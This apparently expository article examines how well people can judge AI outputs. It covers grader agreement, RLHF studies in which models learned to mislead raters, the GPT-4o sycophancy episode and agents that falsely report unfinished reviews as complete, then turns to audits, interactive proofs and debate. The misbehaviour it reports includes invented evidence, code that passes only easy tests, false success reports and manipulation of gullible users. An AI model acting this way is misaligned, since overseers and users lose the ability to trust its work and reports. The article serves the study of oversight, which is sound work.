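Graders agreed most often about the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work was easier to tell from a professional's and that graders rarely preferred it. But graders who rarely prefer one side will often agree even if they ignore the details of the task. Two graders who independently pick the professional's work at random 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% if they each pick it half the time. So a fall in agreement as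 models catch up with professionals does not prove that graders are losing the ability to judge.

The same effect can raise agreement again once models win most comparisons. In the 2025 study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Two graders who each favoured the model at random 85% of the time would agree on about 74% of comparisons, slightly more than the experts did in 2025.

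More recent figures are incomplete. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). On an adapted version of the benchmark, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and a 45-point gap means the lower-rated model should win about 44% of comparisons between the two.

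A high win rate does not mean the work is good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and need no follow-up, but people in ordinary jobs often have to work out what the task is, so a model can beat a professional on GDPval and still fall short in an office.

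An hour of expert time per comparison is expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with AI judges. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a Gemini model matched human experts' decisions on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), about as often as experts matched each other in the original study. With only 32 comparisons, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. Agreement also doesn't measure how often the model or the experts were right.

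### Physicians and newer models

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence of what happens when models improve but experts stay the same. This OpenAI benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations. The researchers asked physicians to write the best reply they could to some of them. One group could start from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models, and another from replies by its April 2025 models. An AI model then scored all the replies against criteria that physicians had written for each conversation.

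The physicians improved on the older models' replies, but on average they could not improve on the replies of models about seven months newer.

Improving a reply takes more than judging it, because a physician has to notice a weakness and fix it without introducing another. A physician who cannot improve a good reply may still have no trouble preferring it to a worse one. Some physicians may also have made sensible edits that the criteria did not reward, such as cutting a long reply down to what a worried patient would read. HealthBench therefore shows the point at which physicians' edits stopped raising the score, but well beyond that point physicians may still choose the better of two replies more often than chance.

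### Unlimited time and missed errors

Raters can miss serious errors even when they have plenty of time. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people evaluate summaries written by a model. According to Casper and colleagues, the evaluators missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time to look for them. One plausible explanation is that checking a summary properly means returning to the source for every claim, which is tedious, and a summary that reads well gives raters little reason to do so.

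A rater who misses half of the errors can still pick the better output more often than chance, depending on how they choose when they miss one. Suppose one summary has a critical error, the other is sound, and the rater notices the error half the time. If the rater guesses when they miss it, they pick the sound summary 75% of the time. But if the faulty summary is better written and the rater picks it whenever they miss the error, they are right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

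Raters may also notice an error and forgive it. A summary is normally called faithful only if its source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether people apply this rule when they give a summary a single label. Five AI models judged each sentence in four collections of labelled summaries, and the researchers combined these judgements by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. For a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

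If people applied the strict rule, their labels should track the minimum more closely than the mean. The labels instead tracked the mean more closely in two of the collections, whichever of the five AI models was the judge. In the other two collections, this was true with three of the five models. An AI judge that makes many mistakes could produce this pattern by accident, because one false alarm is enough to change the minimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and found that the judges' error rates were low enough for the test to be valid.

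They also looked for individual mistakes in the labels. They counted a summary as suspicious if it was labelled faithful but each of the five AI models flagged at least one sentence in it as unsupported. Across the four collections, between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful were suspicious. An annotator then checked 78 flagged sentences against their sources and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The share confirmed ranged from 50% to 89% depending on the collection.

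These figures do not give the *wrong-acceptance rate*, the share of incorrect outputs that a rater accepts, because that would require knowing how many faulty summaries people rejected. They also come from few sentences and one annotator. HaluEval, the collection with the 89% rate, is weak evidence about raters. Its summaries labeled faithful come from a set of news summaries known to contain leftover website text, so some of the confirmed faults may be flaws in the data that no rater considered. The other large effect came from AggreFact-Other, where the annotator confirmed 22 of 28 flagged sentences.

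If people give partial credit, longer outputs should make the problem worse. One false sentence lowers the mean score to 0.67 in a three-sentence summary but only to 0.95 in a twenty-sentence report. Partial credit can be meaningless for a program or a proof, since a single wrong line may make the whole thing fail.

### A near tie in generated video

*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how easily too few votes can be mistaken for a limit of human judgement. The study gave nine AI agents an hour per task to make a finished video with sound by writing code. The 239 tasks ranged from classroom lessons to recreations of classic games. Raters saw the request and two videos side by side, without knowing which agents had made them, and could choose either video, a tie or "both bad".

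The ratings fell into three tiers. GPT-6 Astra (1242 Elo points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1203) led, five agents formed a middle group, and Gemini 3.8 Flash (723) and GPT-5.6 Sol (705) came last. The raters' votes did not establish which of the top two was better. The estimated probability that GPT-6 Astra was ahead was 69%.

The small number of votes is enough to explain why they did not separate the top two agents, even if people can still rank the best videos. The published win rates and their margins of error imply 46 decisive votes involving GPT-6 Astra, 58 involving Claude Opus 5.5 and 214 in total. Spread evenly over the 36 possible pairs of agents, that is about six votes per pair. A lead of 39 Elo points corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons, and by Lee's rule, detecting it reliably would take about 840 comparisons. The votes also did not separate the bottom two agents,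 and it is not plausible that their videos were too good to judge.

Researchers would need several hundred more comparisons of the top two to tell whether raters can't distinguish them or there were just too few votes. They would preferably also have an independent measure of which videos were better, but that is difficult to get because the tasks have no correct video to compare with. Diao and colleagues compared the raters' choices with the average scores of three panels of AI judges. The panels agreed with the raters on 63% of pairs when the panels' scores for the two videos were close, and on 86% when they were far apart. Closer videos are harder to order consistently, but the agreement rates don't establish whether the raters or the panels were right.

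Raters could mark both videos in a pair as bad. On the pairs they marked this way, the AI panels gave an average score of 3.81 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.83 they gave on pairs where raters chose a winner. Without this option, the form would have recorded a preference for one of two unacceptable videos.

### Judging style but not correctness

A rater can lose the ability to judge one quality of an output while still being able to judge another. GDPval's experts tended to favour Claude Opus 4.1 for its appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for its accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. A grader can assess a slide's layout at a glance, but may need most of an hour to check the figures on it. With five minutes per comparison instead of an hour, the grader can still be swayed by the layout but may not have time to check the figures.

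When raters lack time to check everything, training data made from their choices probably rewards layout more than they would want if they had that time. A choice between A and B combines every quality the rater considered, so it does not show which ones they could assess. Asking raters to judge presentation and correctness separately would help, if they could also answer "I could not check".

Tools also change what a rater can judge. In the video study, nearly a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's playable videos had no soundtrack, which anyone watching could notice. No rater could see that a video ran at 30.01 frames per second instead of 30, but a simple program found such faults immediately. AI judges also missed faults. When Diao and colleagues deliberately damaged videos, one AI judge reported every fault in the picture but never mentioned sound that arrived up to a second and a half late, and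 often praised the timing.

The level of difficulty at which human judgement fails therefore depends on the task, the rater, the time available and the tools, and it can differ between two qualities of the same output. In the leap-year example, the rater can easily tell which program has clearer comments but not which one counts correctly. With a calendar and the suggestion to try the year 2100, the same rater can answer both questions in a minute.

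## What does training on such comparisons do to a model?

Lang and colleagues proved that, for an idealised rater, training on human judgements can favour outputs that look good over outputs that are good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with gold labels. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

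The experiment separately tracked the gold label, the verdict of a rater with limited time, and the training reward that stands in for that rater. This showed whether a higher reward led to more correct outputs or only to more approval.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their raters worked. The raters wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

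The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, for 250 questions per task. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an output. They judged outputs one at a time, not in pairs.

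In all three settings raters approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed:

| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong-acceptance rate, before and after | Raters' overall error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
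| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The wrong-acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions the model failed.

An overall error of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair to the raters, because "not sure" counted as a rejection, so doubt about a correct answer counted as an error. The wrong-acceptance rate avoids this problem because it counts only raters who leaned towards accepting.

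Raters spent a little longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for most raters, not just a gullible few. They rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question settings and for 90% in programming, although that last figure is nine out of only ten programmers.

### What the models had learned

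The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. When asked what redirecting money to open-access journals would do, both versions defended the wrong answer. The original made a loose argument about publishers' savings, while the trained version produced what looked like quotations, full of precise economic figures. A rater agreed with the trained version, citing the statistics.

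The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, the model more often kept to the same wrong answer throughout, and the flaws in its reasoning were subtler.

The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters could not follow the code, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the fault easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the rater wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

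None of this depends on the model having any information about its raters. A program that handles little beyond simple cases will pass simple tests, whoever writes them. In the leap-year example, both date programs would pass tests that use a birthday and today's date, so a reward based on those two tests would favour neither. If Program B's approach were easier to find by chance during training, training would settle on it.

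### Training on the gold label instead

Any training that improves a model might remove its obvious errors first and leave the subtle ones, which would by itself make the remaining mistakes harder to spot. To check this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the gold label as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions.

Correctness went up this time. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the wrong-acceptance rate rose much less than before. Because nothing rewarded the arguments, they were mostly unconvincing, and raters often answered "not sure". On programs, raters' confidence better predicted whether the program worked. The control suggests that the reward caused the harm, since the same kind of training did far less harm when the reward tracked correctness.

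Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading outputs with a detector that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Earlier work had tested this kind of detector on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. In that test, the detector separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where chance is 50%. An improved version did little better than chance on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained.

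A detector that works on planted deception may thus fail on deception that arises by accident. The test covered only one family of detectors, so another might do better. There may also have been nothing to detect. A sleeper agent has a trigger that switches it between two modes, but a model that has merely learned to pass easy tests may produce its right and wrong programs in much the same way.

### How realistic was the training?

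Wen and colleagues presented their result as arising under standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disagree in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, and went through the code to find out why.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage. They received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could score how convincing the argument sounded but could not check it against the passage. The model being trained received only the opening of each passage, which Chandna and colleagues estimate was too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. In those cases the model could not learn to answer correctly and could only guess and then defend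 its guess.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer base model that could hold it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone was not enough to reproduce the original pattern.

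The rerun covered one of the three settings and involved no human raters. In the programming setting, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

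Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the passage out deliberately, although the paper does not mention this. They wanted to simulate people who have no time to check a long article, as earlier experiments on oversight had done. They added that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that they had neither prompted nor trained the models to deceive anyone. They argued that misleading people was still unintended, because the reward models' flaws are different enough from those of real people.

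Most of this dispute is about the word "standard", and the critics have the better case on that point. A developer who found that the reward model had no access to the passage would normally fix the problem. The question results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but still informative about what happens when a reward depends on persuasiveness alone. Unlike the reward models, the raters had the passage, yet they still accepted many more wrong answers. The successful rerun fits the same account, because accuracy improved once the reward model could detect it.

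The criticism applies less to the programming result, but the reward there was also crude. It used only the two easiest of 34 available tests, which few developers would do. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and all the raters for a given task had similar skills. Giving raters more time might have shrunk the effect considerably, since people without a time limit had supplied the gold labels for the questions.

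### Customers who are satisfied too early

Other experiments have used feedback from the person who receives the answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from simulated users. In one scenario, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket, but the user could not see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. This resembles the hidden installation failure that Lang and colleagues analysed.

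In another scenario, some users welcomed encouragement of harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Spot checks could easily miss this behaviour, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have about a 36% chance of including none of those users. The model could recognise these users fairly easily, though, because the experiment supplied background notes implying they were gullible or dependent. Filtering the training data with an AI judge helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

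In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping chatbots, with an AI model playing the customer. They trained the first to maximise the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and the second on ratings that the customer gave after learning how the purchase might turn out. Two hundred human participants then each shopped with one of the chatbots.

At the end of the conversation, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. They then learned whether the product met their requirements. Satisfaction with the first chatbot dropped to 2.65, while satisfaction with the second barely changed, at 3.71. Buyers regretted 64% of purchases made with the first and 23% of those made with the second. On a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and an unsuitable purchase scores −1, customers of the first chatbot averaged −0.16, worse than buying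 nothing. A developer who had only the first set of ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

The remedy is attractive where consequences appear soon and are easy to recognise. The date program's fault might not matter to a customer until a lease runs past 2100, so the remedy would help less there unless the simulated outcome happened to include such a lease.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same researchers (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether such a chatbot, given the product listings, would claim that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. Before RLHF, it made this claim in 11.8% of cases where the product lacked the feature and 20.9% of cases where the listing did not say. After RLHF for immediate satisfaction, the figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

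To test whether the model had lost track of the facts, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each answer as an estimate of its internal belief. Its beliefs had changed less than its claims, so a detector that looks for a gap between the two could find one in the shop experiment. The question-answering model, by contrast, was given only part of a passage and often lacked the information it needed to answer. But the shop models were small and trained only on simulated satisfaction, whereas developers of commercial models normally combine several rewards.

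### The GPT-4o update

A commercial model went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. It was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT‑4o made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it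 said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release did not stop the update. It did well on automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and trial results instead, a decision it later called wrong.

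The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial, even a large one. The testers' unease was vaguer, but they were judging the model against a description of how it should behave. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before release, and to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics are good.

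The episode is limited evidence about RLHF in general. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. Users who rate replies to their own messages also have more reason to enjoy flattery than paid raters do. The fault lasted only days because it was easy to see once many people were using the model. If an update had instead made faulty programs look more correct, users and expert testers might not have noticed.

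### Work that looks finished

In 2026, models often work for hours as agents and then report what they did, and the person who assigned the task may read little besides the report. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes models that skip the awkward parts of a large task and present the result as complete. The problem was worst on work that is hard to check. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, the models usually admitted at once that they had not.

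Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. The evidence is one person's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult projects. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller on comparable tasks within a year, but expects it to persist where even experts often disagree about the result.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured the behaviour in September 2026 in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and used the logs to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete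 runs. The agent claimed a full review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the unopened files in 27.5%. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the faults that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened everything. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users had a warning. The researchers made the jobs demanding, so these rates do not carry over to everyday tasks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

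These reports may have come about because raters could not tell finished work from unfinished. Smyth and colleagues consider that explanation and cite Wen and colleagues in support, but they did not test it. Current models also learn from automatic checks and AI graders, so human raters may have played only a small part. Another possibility is that the practice tasks were easy enough for the models to finish every time. Doing the work and reporting it done would then have earned the same reward, and nothing in training would have separated the two until the tasks got harder. A better grader would address the first cause, but addressing the second would require practice on tasks that models fail to finish.

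According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced the o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure, which it says reduced the problem. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

The same problem occurs in ordinary use, at a lower rate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent added code to set up a database and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The code discarded every command that would have created a table, and the user found out only after restarting the server and getting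 the same errors. Of 339 such claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated success.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the log of what the agent did. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same AI model scored about 80% when given the same logs but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

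## What can an auditor do that a rater cannot, and which errors stay out of reach?

Yang and colleagues' detector did a small audit each time it compared an agent's report with the log. A rater with the same report and log would instead have judged whether the report as a whole was better than another one.

### One fault instead of a verdict

A rater comparing two outputs must weigh everything about them and choose one, while an auditor only needs to find one fault that they can demonstrate to someone else. The auditor can spend all their time on the part that looks most suspicious, run tests, ask the system to justify a step, and report that they could not check the rest.

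A rater needs more than tools to become an auditor. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run their own tests, but they had to judge every program after ten minutes, regardless of what their tests had covered.

In the leap-year example, Program B counts 45,656 days in a lease from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2151. The right answer is 45,655, but nobody could tell by looking at the number. An auditor with a trusted calendar can find the error if they test suitable dates. If they draw both dates at random from the years 2000 to 2499, a single test will probably expose it, because about 72% of pairs have the end of February 2100, 2200 or 2300 between them. Even a million tests with dates from 1901 to 2099 would not expose it, and the rater who tried a birthday and today's date was testing within that range.

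The auditor's finding is narrower than a rater's choice because it proves that Program B is wrong but not that Program A is better. A might fail in some other way. To rank the programs, someone would have to audit both and then weigh their faults against each other, which is a rater's job.

### How much a sample can find

Nobody can inspect every part of a large piece of work, so auditors often check a random sample. Suppose a share f of the parts is faulty, the auditor checks n of them, and the auditor recognises a fault with probability r when looking straight at it. Then:

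P(at least one fault found) = 1 − (1 − f × r)ⁿ

The table is based on 50 checks, with 5% of parts faulty. The last column is for an auditor who first thought it equally likely that 5% of the parts were faulty or that none were, and then found no faults.

| Inspected faults recognised | Chance of finding at least one | Chance that 5% are faulty, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | 7% |
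| 30% | 53% | 32% |
| None | 0% | 50% |

An auditor who cannot recognise faults learns nothing from a clean result, however many parts they check. Sampling also usually misses rare faults. If one part in 10,000 is faulty, 50 random checks have only a 0.5% chance of including it, so even an auditor who would recognise the fault at once will almost always miss it.

An auditor who recognizes 30% of faults may be inattentive, with a 30% chance of noticing any given fault. A second auditor who independently checks the same parts then raises the chance of finding at least one fault from 53% to about 73%. But the auditor may instead lack knowledge, always noticing certain kinds of fault, which make up 30% of the total, and never noticing the others. A second auditor with the same education would then find nothing that the first had missed.

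Once training begins, the auditor's ignorance is the more dangerous problem. Suppose developers reward a model for passing the audit, and the model stops producing the kinds of fault that the auditor notices. The share of faulty parts falls from 5% to 3.5%, but the audit now finds nothing and would still find nothing if the remaining faults became ten times as common. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when the programs their trained model wrote had fewer of the errors that raters look for first but were correct no more often. Training for approval thus shifts faults towards kinds the checker cannot recognise, and an auditor is no better than a rater at finding those. Keeping an audit out of training helps, but developers who adjust a model until it passes are in effect training against the audit by hand.

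### Witnesses and random checks

Computer scientists have long studied how a weak checker can hold a strong but untrusted party to account. The simplest method is to demand a witness, which is evidence the checker can verify directly. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a minute, and the checker need not trust whoever supplied the factors or know how they found them. For suitably chosen thousand-digit numbers, an ordinary computer cannot feasibly find the factors but can still multiply them instantly. The method assumes only that a witness exists, that someone can find it, and that the checker can verify it.

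A checker can even confirm work that nobody understands. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The proof came with a computer-checkable certificate, apparently before anyone had understood the argument.

When no short witness is available, a checker may be able to verify a claim by asking random questions instead. In an *interactive proof*, a checker with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim, and a dishonest one has only a small probability of convincing it of a false claim.

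A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows why random checks can be much stronger than ordinary sampling. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two 100-by-100 tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Redoing the work takes a million multiplications. The checker instead picks a random column x of zeros and ones, multiplies B by x, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times x, which takes about 30,000 multiplications at most. The two answers always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if even one of C's 10,000 entries is wrong, so five rounds miss the error at most once in 32. Recalculating one entry at random would catch a single error only once in 10,000 tries.

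The test works because one wrong entry in the product makes half of all possible checks fail. Most human work has no such structure. A false sentence on page 40 of a report usually has no effect on page 12, so an auditor who checks only page 12 will usually miss it.

### A checker who makes mistakes

Classical theory also assumes that the checker carries out every step correctly, as a computer would. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. In their model a person questions an AI system about a fixed claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. Even if every botched check ends in a pass, the chance that a false claim passes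 is at most:

1 − c × (1 − q)

With q = 0.95 and c = 0.3 this is 0.985 per check, and fifty checks give the 53% in the table above.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the person can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, say 5%, whatever strategy the AI system uses. They also prove that when the claim is true and the system is honest, the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly. Adding checks therefore makes accepting a false claim less likely, but it also gives a true claim more chances to be rejected.

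The main example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement before the questioning starts, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then draws requirements at random and checks the relevant entries against the original records. If there are 100 requirements and one conflict, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the conflict. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, limiting the chance of accepting this schedule to 5% requires 332 passed checks. The chance of doing all 332 correctly is less than one in a trillion, so the second guarantee provides almost no assurance about a schedule without conflicts.

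Random drawing is a poor method here. Going through the whole list twice takes 200 checks and would catch the conflict 99% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Random drawing makes more sense when the list is too long to finish and faults are common, or when a single fault shows up in many of the possible checks, as in Freivalds' test.

Zhang and colleagues also work out when several small checks beat one large one. In their example, a person who multiplies two tables in full gets the right answer 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could get through up to 6.2% of the time, which is more than the target allows. Five rounds of Freivalds' test, with the same total effort, lower that bound to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. These reliability figures are assumptions, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet the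 target too.

The condition on c is hard to satisfy because it must hold at every point in the conversation and against every possible system, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder. An average success rate from a trial with volunteers would not show that the condition holds. The claim must also be definitely true or false, which excludes contested judgements and creative work.

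The paper reports simulations, without human participants, in which a smaller AI model questioned a larger one and could choose its own questions. On difficult science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. There, questioning the stronger model no longer helped the weaker one tell right answers from wrong ones, and may have made it slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

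### Debate before a weaker judge

A checker who does not know what to ask could use a second system, as strong as the first, to choose the questions. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name *debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and try to expose flaws in each other's case, and a person decides who won.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from code review in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system submits a large change to a program, and a second objects that one of the functions returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a shared library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now has to look up a version number, but doesn't need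 to have read the rest of the code.

The 2018 paper proved that with debaters of unlimited power, a judge with modest computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out which side can force a win in many board games. The judge needs to follow only one line of argument, because each debater has an incentive to pick the line that hurts the other most.

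Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge needs to read only a few bits, a number that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. For a computation of about a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. The result again assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, and also that every step follows exact rules.

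Because real systems have limited power, a dishonest debater can break a simple question into a thousand claims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. The honest debater may know there is a mistake somewhere, but has to name a claim to dispute and will almost certainly name a sound one. Beth Barnes described these *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after they came up in experiments with people.

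Later protocols avoid the problem but have drawbacks. In 2024 Brown-Cohen and others showed that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win if the other side has to write out its complete argument in a form people can judge. For the code change, the other side would have to write documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

The 2025 protocol instead gives the debaters different jobs. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If Alice has hidden a mistake so well that neither of them can find it, Bob gives every smaller claim a low probability, Alice cannot show that any one estimate is unreasonable, and she loses. In code review, she would have to supply enough tests that the program is probably right even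 if Bob doubts each test a little.

Alice can be sure of winning a true case only if it is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. (An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and co-authors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.) False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, but some true arguments lose as well. Irving points out that Alice also has to know how to answer the claims correctly.

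*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the words "on average" with a simpler protocol and explains stability with an example. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding one that does not support the claim. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one mistake would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to single errors.

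Alice may in turn have to defend the chosen paper by breaking it into 99 smaller claims. Five such levels would produce about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. In each debate, Bob's random choices have at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of reaching a false claim, so about 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of catching Alice. Each debate ends with one human judgement. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming something about how human judgement works.

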